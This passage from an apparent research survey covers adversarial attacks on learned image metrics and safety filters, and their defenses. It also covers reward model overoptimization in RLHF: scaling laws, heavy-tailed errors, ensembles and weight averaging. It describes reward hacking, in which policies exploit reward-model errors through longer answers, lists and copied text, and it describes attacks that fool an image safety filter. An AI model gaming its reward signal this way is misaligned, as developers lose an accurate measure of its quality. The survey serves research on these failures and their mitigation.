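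The defense was much weaker on the LPIPS dataset, where the score fell from 74.0% to 19.0% under the first attack. The two candidates in that dataset are distorted copies of the same small patch, so the margins between them are probably smaller, which would let an attacker reverse the ranking with a smaller change.

Croce and colleagues also tested a filter for pornographic images that gives each new image the label of the most similar image in a labeled collection. The attacker tries to make an unsafe image score as similar to safe ones, which is a direct search for falsely high similarity scores. The attacker knew the image model but not the collection, and could change each pixel by up to 8 gray levels. Without an attack, the filter caught about 92% of unsafe images with either robust or ordinary CLIP. Under attack, it caught 75.0% with robust CLIP and 4.2% with ordinary CLIP.

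They then combined robust CLIP with an existing detector. Either one could reject an image on its own, unlike the networks in DreamSim. In a two-category version of the test, the existing detector caught 28.2% of attacked unsafe images, robust CLIP caught 82.8%, and the combination caught at least 91.0%. They counted an image as caught if at least one detector had withstood an attack aimed at it alone. This gives a lower bound for the same attacks, because a real attacker would have to fool both detectors with one image. The combination also rejected more safe images. Without an attack, it accepted 89.6% of them, compared with 98.2% for the existing detector alone. The gain depends on what the attacker knows. An attack that used the existing detector's full internals reduced that detector's detection rate to zero, so it would then add nothing to robust CLIP.

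### What an optimizer finds without a small budget

Those tests all change a real image slightly, whereas feature inversion starts from a gray image with faint noise and allows much larger changes. The optimizer has 500 steps to make the image's embedding match that of a target photograph, without access to the photograph itself. Croce and colleagues allowed a total change of length 100, which is about 66 gray levels per value on average and 16 times the length of the largest change used to train robust CLIP.

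They reconstructed 100 photographs this way. With ordinary CLIP, the results looked like noise, yet CLIP gave them an average similarity of 0.99 to the photographs, where 1 is a perfect match. DINO gave the same images 0.07. With robust CLIP, the optimizer recovered the subject, colors and layout, and sometimes details as small as lettering. Robust CLIP gave these images 1.00 and DINO 0.43.

The optimizer reached a nearly perfect score in both cases, but with adversarial training, the high-scoring images resembled the target. Developers similarly want outputs that score highly on a reward model to be good. It is encouraging that training on tiny changes had this effect even far from any real photograph.

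However, the result leaves some doubt. Some reconstructions were mirror images of the original, and robust CLIP hardly distinguishes the two. DINO's 0.43 could reflect harmless blur and distortion, or it could mean that part of the match is still specific to CLIP. Nobody collected human ratings that would settle this. It is also uncertain how well a second scorer works as a check. The robust CLIP trained with labels gave ordinary CLIP's noise images an average score of 0.64, but it is hard to say how bad that is without knowing how it scores unrelated photographs.

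A related experiment is closer to the situation of a reward model, which has no target image to recover. Croce and colleagues optimized images to raise CLIP's score for how well they matched a caption. Ordinary CLIP again produced mostly noise, while robust CLIP produced clearly recognizable subjects, although they were less realistic than the reconstructed photographs.

They also tried averaging the score over 32 randomly altered views of the image at each step, much as E-LPIPS does. With this change, even ordinary CLIP produced meaningful pictures. Robust CLIP's pictures were still better and had less fine-grained noise, so the two defenses seem to complement each other. The evidence for both caption experiments is a selection of example images, which shows the difference clearly but doesn't measure how often the optimizer still finds false high scores.

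### Training no-reference metrics to resist attacks

Metrics that rate a single image have no reference to anchor their scores. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, tried to make such metrics less sensitive to small changes. If an attacker can move each pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change in the score $f$ is approximately

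$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\approx\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert_1,$$

where the last term adds up the absolute sensitivity to every pixel value. Individually harmless sensitivities can add up to a lot. Suppose a score on a 100-point scale changes by only 0.0001 points when one value moves by one gray level. If all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image move by 4 levels in the worst direction, the score changes by about 60 points.

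Training directly on this sum would be slow, so Liu and colleagues estimated it by taking one small step in the worst direction, $\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x f)$, and measuring how much the score changed. They added the square of that change, divided by the step size, to the training loss. This resembles adversarial training with a one-step attack, but it penalizes the change in score instead of the error against a human rating.

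The table shows rank correlation with human ratings before and after this training. The attack takes a single step along the sign of the gradient.

| Metric | No attack, before | No attack, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899 | 0.859 | 0.021 | 0.810 |
| MANIQA | 0.876 | 0.871 | 0.417 | 0.772 |
| DBCNN | 0.866 | 0.856 | −0.318 | 0.200 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.832 | 0.820 | −0.375 | −0.347 |

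The benefit ranged from very large for HyperIQA to almost none for LinearityIQA. The test favored the method because the attack moves in the same direction as the step that training penalizes. Against the attack that Zhang, Li and colleagues had developed with human viewers, DBCNN improved from −0.127 to 0.643 and LinearityIQA from 0.477 to 0.567. The method limits how far scores move but does not directly protect their order. Under the one-step attack, the typical change in LinearityIQA's scores fell from 48 points to 37, which was still enough to scramble the ranking.

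Ordinary adversarial training would give an attacked image the original's human rating, but visible noise lowers true quality, so someone has to decide what rating the attacked image deserves. Training a reward model on altered text raises the same question, since an edit can change how good an answer is. In their 2024 benchmark of defenses, Gushchin and colleagues lowered each attacked image's rating according to the damage measured by SSIM or LPIPS. SSIM worked better than LPIPS, and limiting training attacks to 2 gray levels worked better than allowing 4 or 8. LPIPS is easy to fool, so it is a risky choice for correcting the ratings.

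Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, avoided new ratings altogether. Their metric, which compares an image with a reference, trains on batches that mix attacked images with clean "anchor" images whose ratings it already predicts well. If an image's original rating lies between those of two anchors, its score after the attack should too, and the loss penalizes any score outside that range. They prove that the metric's largest error in the batch is then at most

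$$\varepsilon+\eta+R\,\delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on the anchors, $\eta$ is the largest gap in rating between an image and its nearest anchors, $R$ is the range of ratings and $\delta$ is the remaining loss. On a ten-point scale with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\eta=0.25$ and $\delta=0.01$, the error is at most 0.45 points. Unlike LipSim's certificate, this bound covers only the attacked images in the batch and says nothing about a stronger attack on the same pictures.

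The method raised rank correlation with human ratings from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84 under four white-box attacks not used in training. Earlier defenses reached correlations within about 0.05 of these, so most of the improvement probably comes from adversarial training in general rather than from the anchors.

### Cleaning the image, or adding noise to it

Many of the 25 defenses in the 2024 benchmark try to clean the image before scoring it. Like mirroring, they often lost most of their effect when the attacker took them into account. With DISCO, a network designed to remove attacks, the average shift in score was 8.6% of the metric's range when the attacker ignored the defense and 55.3% when the attacker accounted for it. A differentiable version of JPEG compression held up better, with shifts of 11.9% and 32.4%.

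DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image generator, limited the second kind of attacker to 27.6%. But it took 2.6 seconds per image and lowered the metrics' correlation with human ratings on clean images from 0.748 to 0.566. Cleaning is a particular problem for quality metrics because it can remove the flaws they are supposed to rate along with the attack. Gushchin and colleagues concluded that no defense worked in every scenario.

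Median smoothing turns a metric into a self-ensemble with a provable guarantee. It scores many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and takes the median. If an attacker changes the image by a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$, the new median must lie between the $\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ percentiles of the original noisy scores, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\epsilon$ is half of $\sigma$, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The proof works for any metric, but the guarantee is useful only if the noisy scores are close together. More noise protects against larger changes but also hides more of the image.

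Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, measured how well LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim still agree with human ratings after smoothing. Median smoothing gave an average rank correlation of 0.54 at $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.14 at $\sigma=0.5$. Removing the noise before scoring raised these to at most 0.78 and 0.50. Their own method, which adds the noise to the network's internal features instead of the pixels, kept a correlation of 0.89 at both settings. Part of that advantage may come from training, because they fitted a new scoring module to human ratings from the same database.

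The guarantee is also only an estimate at the pixel level, whereas LipSim's is proven. The proof limits changes to the features, and Shumitskaya and colleagues convert that limit into one on pixels by assuming that the features respond linearly to the image. But a network's sensitivity can rise sharply after a small change to the image. In a direct test with ten attack steps, one metric's scores rose by up to 60% without the defense and fell with it, as they should for a visibly damaged image. However, ten steps is a mild test for a defense that relies on random noise. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack on randomized classifiers needed more than a thousand steps to reach full strength.

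## 2022 to 2024: Reward model overoptimization measured and compared with adversarial attack

The attacks on perceptual metrics show how wrong a score can be at the end of a search. They rarely show how true quality changed during the search, because people would have to rate the images at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI tracked this change for reward models throughout optimization. They used a larger reward model in place of people to avoid collecting a huge number of human ratings.

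### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs written by a language model. They set aside a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

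The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast true quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, not from theory, so they tested the best-of-$n$ formula on new data. They had chosen it using runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well with $n$ up to 60,000.

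The winner's curse can't explain the decline, because if the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of true quality, true quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to optimized answers that were unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it when answers are already too long.

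Another weakness of the experiment is that the gold model has the same kind of architecture as the proxies, so they may make the same errors. When both score an answer too highly, the experiment doesn't count it as an error. If people judged the answers instead, true quality could peak earlier in optimization.

### Where the peak falls

Suppose $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The gain is then $d-0.25d^2$, which peaks at $d=2$, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. With the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$, the gain changes with $n$ as follows.

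| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, the gain from best-of-$n$ stays close to its maximum over a wide range of $n$, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Sixteen draws achieve 90% of the possible gain, and drawing nearly seven times the optimal number loses only 5% of it.

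Reinforcement learning moves the policy much faster. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. By their formula, the gold score peaks at a distance of $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls back to its starting value at $e$ times that distance. The location of the peak is therefore very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. If $a/b$ rises from 3 to 4, the policy can move 2.7 times as far before the gold score starts to fall.

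Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a given proxy score, so KL divergence isn't a comparable measure of optimization across the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't raise the gold score.

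Some newer methods adjust the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimize, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the true score.

### The effect of model size and data

Larger reward models were more resistant to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, while $b$ was steadily lower for larger proxies. A larger proxy therefore gave about the same early improvement, but the policy could be optimized further against it before true quality declined.

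Reward models of every size also improved with more data, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, they did little better than guessing. Above it, larger models generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help. However, $a$ and $b$ changed less regularly with data than with model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiment produced no explicit law for data, and it analyzes the number of comparisons and the distance the policy may move as separate budgets. A developer therefore can't use the 2022 results to calculate how many new labels would make another nat of optimization safe.

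Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons are about equally robust, whether they reached that error through more parameters or more training data. This was not true of perceptual metrics, where E-LPIPS predicted human choices as well as LPIPS but was about five times harder to fool. The results probably differ because the reward models all shared one design. Ordinary accuracy may be a reasonable guide to robustness among similar models but a poor one across different designs.

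Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both reached their peak gold score at nearly the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes. They also warned that their formulas might not hold for a policy that could deliberately manipulate its reward model, which theirs could not.

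### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty discourages unusual outputs, but how well it prevents overoptimization depends on how rare the reward model's largest errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzed this by writing the proxy score as true quality $V$ plus an error $X$.

Imagine a policy that copies the starting model almost all the time, but with probability $c/t$ produces an answer whose error exceeds some large value $t$. These rare answers raise the average proxy score by roughly $c$ or more. The KL divergence is approximately

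$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)},$$

where $P(X>t)$ is the chance that the starting model makes such an answer. If that chance shrinks like $e^{-t}$, the cost stays near $c$ however large $t$ becomes, so there is no bargain to find. If it shrinks only like $t^{-3}$, the cost falls toward zero. With $c=10$ and $t=1{,}000$, the policy pays about 0.15 nats for a gain of at least 10. With $t$ equal to a million, it pays about 0.0003 nats for the same gain.

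Errors of the second kind are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies stay arbitrarily close to the starting model and are no better than it, yet earn arbitrarily high rewards. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They proved only that such policies exist. Training might not find them, and Kwa and colleagues consider other outcomes more likely under an ordinary penalty.

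They also proved a more hopeful result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. A reward model could score very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large random errors on middling ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, yet under strong selection nearly all the top scores would go to middling answers that it overrates.

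To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They then used an optimizer to search for token sequences with high scores. The best sequence found scored only moderately above normal text and was extremely unlikely under the language model. Producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

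This result is reassuring about KL penalties, but only for these two models and this search, which could cover very little of the space of possible texts. It also leaves Gao and colleagues' results unexplained, because light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, so that the features a policy exaggerates to gain undeserved reward also make its answers worse. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

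### The policy as an attacker

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, described reward hacking as an adversarial attack in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). He noted that attackers with moderate resources can probably exploit every current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task. Training a policy to maximize a reward model's score reinforces anything that raises the score, including exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The policy can do this without understanding or intending it, because ordinary gradient descent is enough to find such exploits. Many successful attack algorithms are far simpler than the networks they attack.

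The danger depends on how developers use the scorer. Training a model to imitate human examples creates little incentive to exploit the scorer, since the model only has to match the examples. Using the scorer only to check the finished model also creates no direct incentive, but if developers adjust the training and try again after each failed check, they are slowly searching for a model that can fool the scorer. Gleave considered reinforcement learning against a learned reward model one of the riskiest cases because training directly rewards every successful exploit. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) later supported the premise by training a policy to find such exploits in large, modern reward models.

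Critics replied that ordinary training with human feedback can already correct for this, because developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. When the policy finds an exploit, people rate the bad answers low, and the reward model learns to do the same. The reward model only has to be right about the texts that the current policy tends to write. On this view, poor robustness makes training more expensive because it needs more labels, but doesn't make it fail.

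Gleave largely accepted this for the basic training loop. He thought that at worst the policy would jump from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. But he objected that the number of labels needed could be enormous. It might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task if the reward model generalizes from each correction, but it could grow exponentially if people have to label most exploits one by one. In that case, they might as well rate the policy's outputs directly. He also doubted that the feedback loop would work better than deliberate adversarial training, which had made models harder to attack but left them vulnerable. The remedy also doesn't work where people can't tell that an answer is bad.

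Gao and colleagues had worked out what retraining would achieve under optimistic assumptions. If $k$ reward models in turn each guide an equal share of the total distance $d$, the final gold score is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

For a fixed distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from 8 rounds to 16 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2. If the policy may also move further, the best achievable score grows in proportion to $k$. But the formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same, meaning that each new set of labels makes the reward model as reliable around the new policy as it was around the old one. The two sides disagree about this assumption. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are pessimistic, arguing that policies and scorers that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind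 spots.

### Nine rounds of adversarial training in Go

The board game Go offers a test of whether a model learns general lessons from repeated attacks. Researchers had found a strategy that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger KataGo fails to detect but human amateurs easily learn to avoid. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. Gleave advised the project, so this evidence comes partly from the argument's proponent.

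KataGo's developer had already added hand-made examples of the attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defense, and it won 92% of games with a slight variation on the attack. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer didn't help much, as a newly adapted attacker won 78% of games.

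The remaining defense is closest to repeatedly retraining a reward model. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained the program against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program. The program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker it had trained against, but the final attacker beat the final program up to 90% of the time. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games with another variation of the ring. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. This attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the program searched more positions before each move, so the training had made the program harder to beat.

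The failure to generalize supports Gleave's view. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the program had to learn them one at a time. The attackers could see its network's outputs but not its gradients, much as a policy sees only a reward model's scores.

However, Tseng and colleagues' final test was harsher than the critics' argument requires, because they froze the program and gave a new attacker plenty of time to beat it. With human feedback, developers can retrain the reward model as soon as the exploit appears, and their goal is a good policy rather than an unbeatable reward model. By that standard, the effort needed for each repair matters more. In Go, the attackers used 18 times as much computing power as the defenders over the nine rounds. But the rules of Go determine the winner automatically, while repairing a reward model requires people who can recognize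 the bad answers.

Increasing model size alone may not solve this. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) found that adversarially trained models became clearly more robust with size, while models trained only on ordinary data improved little. This is less encouraging than Gao and colleagues' result for larger reward models, although the policies in that study weren't optimized specifically to find attacks.

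### Two separate literatures

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that researchers who build text metrics and those who build reward models work on nearly the same problem but rarely read each other's work. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total. One result is that each field rediscovers the other's failures. Before reward models became common, researchers had trained language models to maximize metrics that count words shared with a reference text, and the models learned to write disfluent text that scored well.

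Gehrmann also tried CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on a reward model test where the task is to pick which of two translations people preferred. Its accuracy on translations from English into Chinese was 86%, against 80% for GPT-4o. It nearly tied with the best model on English into German but did much worse on translations into English, with 59% against 77% on Chinese into English. In a second test, on whether a source article supports a summary, a metric trained for the task correlated with human judgments at 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the best general language model. These small tests show that a specialized metric can be a strong baseline, but they measure accuracy on existing texts, without any optimization.

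Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods but stay separate, because a metric is a useful check on a policy only if nobody has trained the policy to maximize it. The survey covers text metrics and doesn't discuss attacks on image metrics such as LPIPS. Gao and colleagues called adversarial attacks a closely related field, but drew mainly on work about classifiers.

### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

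Learned perceptual metrics and reward models both learn from human comparisons, and both can agree well with people on ordinary examples but make serious errors on inputs found by an optimizer. The searches that find these errors differ in several ways.

| | Attacks on perceptual metrics | Optimization against reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit | small change in pixel values | KL penalty or early stopping |
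| What the search changes | pixel values, in tiny steps | whole words or parts of words |
| What it learns from the scorer | usually gradients | usually scores of sampled answers |
| Scorer during optimization | fixed | fixed, or retrained between rounds |
| Errors it looks for | false highs, false lows or either | false highs |

A pixel budget and a KL penalty exclude different exploits. A pixel budget allows any pattern of faint noise, even one that would almost never occur in a real photograph. A KL penalty strongly discourages anything that improbable, because the penalty depends on how unlikely the starting policy was to produce it. But it may barely discourage a needlessly long or overconfident answer if the starting policy already writes one now and then. Reward hacking under a KL penalty is therefore more likely to exaggerate a flaw the starting policy already has than to find the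 equivalent of invisible noise. The contrast that codec developers added to raise VMAF is a closer parallel than most white-box attacks on LPIPS.

It is also harder to say what counts as an error in text. Adding faint noise to an image should barely change its score, but changing one word in an answer can reverse its meaning. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that security problems for language models are less clearly defined than those for image classifiers, and harder to solve. However, a person reading an optimized answer can often see what is wrong with it, while an adversarial image may look normal.

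Searching without gradients is slower but still possible. The attackers in Go did it, and Ghildyal and Liu's one-pixel attack on LPIPS used no gradients either. Policies trained by reinforcement learning also make many more attempts than most attacks on metrics do.

The main advantage reward models have over perceptual metrics is that developers can collect new comparisons and retrain a reward model during a project. Engineers usually leave a metric unchanged for years so that they can compare results. Findings from attacks on a fixed metric therefore apply most directly to a reward model that developers train once and then optimize against for a long time. Netflix did repair VMAF, but a new search found a weaker exploit a year later, much as happened in Go.

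Reward hacking depends on false high scores, so the metric experiments most similar to it are Kettunen and colleagues' missed-change attack, Antsiferova and colleagues' tests of no-reference metrics, and Croce and colleagues' optimization of images to match a caption.

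## 2023 to 2026: Ensembles of reward models

To guard against false high scores, developers can train several reward models and combine their scores. If one model overrates a bad answer, the others may rate it correctly. Combining networks has not always made image metrics more robust. Attackers fooled DreamSim, which combines three networks, more easily than they fooled DINO alone. For reward models, the benefit depends partly on how developers combine the scores and much more on whether the models make the same mistakes.

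### The mean, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared several rules for turning the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of $k$ reward models into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{pen}}=\bar r-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The last rule subtracts the variance among the members, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the developer chooses. The following invented example uses five members and $\lambda=0.5$.

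| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bad, overrated by every model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The mean ranks the answer that fooled one model above the decent one, while the minimum and the penalty rank it below. None of these rules helps when every model makes the same mistake. The minimum can also lead to a good answer being rejected because a single model underrates it.

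Taking the minimum also has a technical problem, because training determines only the differences between a model's scores. If one model scores every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others, its score is always the minimum and the other models have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, since the offset lowers it equally for every answer to the prompt.

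*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives cautious rewards from a probability distribution over possible scores. One of its approaches assumes that an adversary can shift that distribution toward lower scores, at a cost measured in KL divergence. If the $k$ members are equally likely to be right, the standard formula for this worst case is

$$R_\tau=-\tau\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-r_i/\tau}\Big).$$

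A very large $\tau$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. When the members' scores are close together, the result is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$, so varying $\tau$ covers all the rules that Coste and colleagues compared.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead divides the reward by a factor that grows with uncertainty. This requires a meaningful zero, because dividing a negative score raises it (halving −4 gives −2). But a reward model trained on comparisons can put zero anywhere.

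### Results with randomly flipped labels

Coste and colleagues used Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design. They had a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters label 46,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller proxies on those labels. Each ensemble had five proxies that started from the same pretrained language model and used the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

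The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies reached a final gold score about 30% higher than the average single proxy with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing disagreement showed no overoptimization in either case, but taking the mean did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

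Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's lowest reward or penalizing disagreement between its models reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss in final quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which left the policy much worse.

The researchers also tracked disagreement during training. With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, but only about 20% under the disagreement penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently finding answers that some members overrated and others didn't, a pattern that *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) also describes. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth member helped little.

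These conditions favored ensembles. Random label flips have no pattern, so different training runs are likely to fit them differently. Human labelers also make consistent mistakes, such as preferring answers that merely sound confident, and every member of an ensemble can learn them. The experiment couldn't detect those mistakes because the gold model both produced the labels and judged the results.

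### Different pretraining helps, but some errors survive

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks. They wanted to know whether the members of an ensemble should differ in pretraining, when a language model first learns from general text, or only in fine-tuning, which later turns it into a reward model. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, using a different sample of text for each copy. They then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

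The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining gave higher scores to each other's top choices than models with different pretraining did, which suggests that they had more mistakes in common.

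The ensembles in the next table each averaged five of the largest models. The win rate is the share of Reddit posts for which an even larger reward model scored the best-of-n summary above one from the original policy.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Judgments from PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, also showed that different pretraining helped with summaries. On a dialogue task, they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble. PaLM 2's judgments also indicated more overoptimization during reinforcement learning than the first judge's had.

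The rule for combining scores made little difference, though the mean usually did as well as any other and the minimum was generally worse. This differs from Coste and colleagues' result with noisy labels, perhaps because members trained on human data share more of their errors, and lowering the score when members disagree can't correct shared errors. The two studies also differed in how much they optimized. Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 answers per prompt, which may be too few to expose the weakness of the mean.

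During reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining were the least likely to show a falling true score. Even so, the researchers found five changes in the policies' outputs that these ensembles failed to prevent:

| Task | What happened during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | about half the answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons |
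| Summaries of Reddit posts | length doubled, and so did the amount of text copied from the post |
| Factual summaries of news | summaries became shorter and left out more of the numbers |

In the Reddit data, the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Every reward model in the ensemble learned to reward length, and the policy then wrote summaries far longer than any that people had preferred. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models tend to disagree about close calls near their training data, but far from that data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. When that happens, a penalty for disagreement does not lower the reward.

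### Averaging weights, and other ways to save computation

An ordinary ensemble has to run every member on every answer. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoided this by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights to make one model. An ensemble of $k$ models with $p$ parameters each needs $kp$ parameters, while the averaged model needs only $p$ (*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, 2024). For five models of 7 billion parameters each, that means 7 billion parameters instead of 35 billion. The developer still has to fine-tune all five, but scoring an answer takes no more compute than with a single reward model.

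Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually ruins them. It can work here because the members start from the same pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and stay fairly close to them. For small changes, member $i$'s score is approximately

$$r(x,y;\theta_i)\approx r(x,y;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta r(x,y;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_i-\theta_0).$$

The right side is linear in $\theta_i$, so averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores. The approximation isn't exact for real fine-tuning, but averaging the weights of models that share their pretraining often still produces an accurate model.

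Weight averaging lacks some of an ensemble's advantages. It produces only one score, so the developer can't take a minimum or penalize disagreement. It also requires models that share pretraining, and in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, ensembles were more effective when their members did not share pretraining.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three small output layers on one shared model, each producing its own score. With true quality measured by a gold model about five times as large, this reduced overoptimization compared with a single output layer. But the output layers use the same internal features, which limits how much their mistakes can differ.

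Ensembles are the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), but a developer can also estimate it from one model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this for a form of reinforcement learning that draws several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Let $A_j$ be answer $j$'s score less the group average, $h_j$ its internal features and $\bar h$ the group's average features. The smallest change to the output layer's weights that would reverse the sign of $A_j$ has length

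$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

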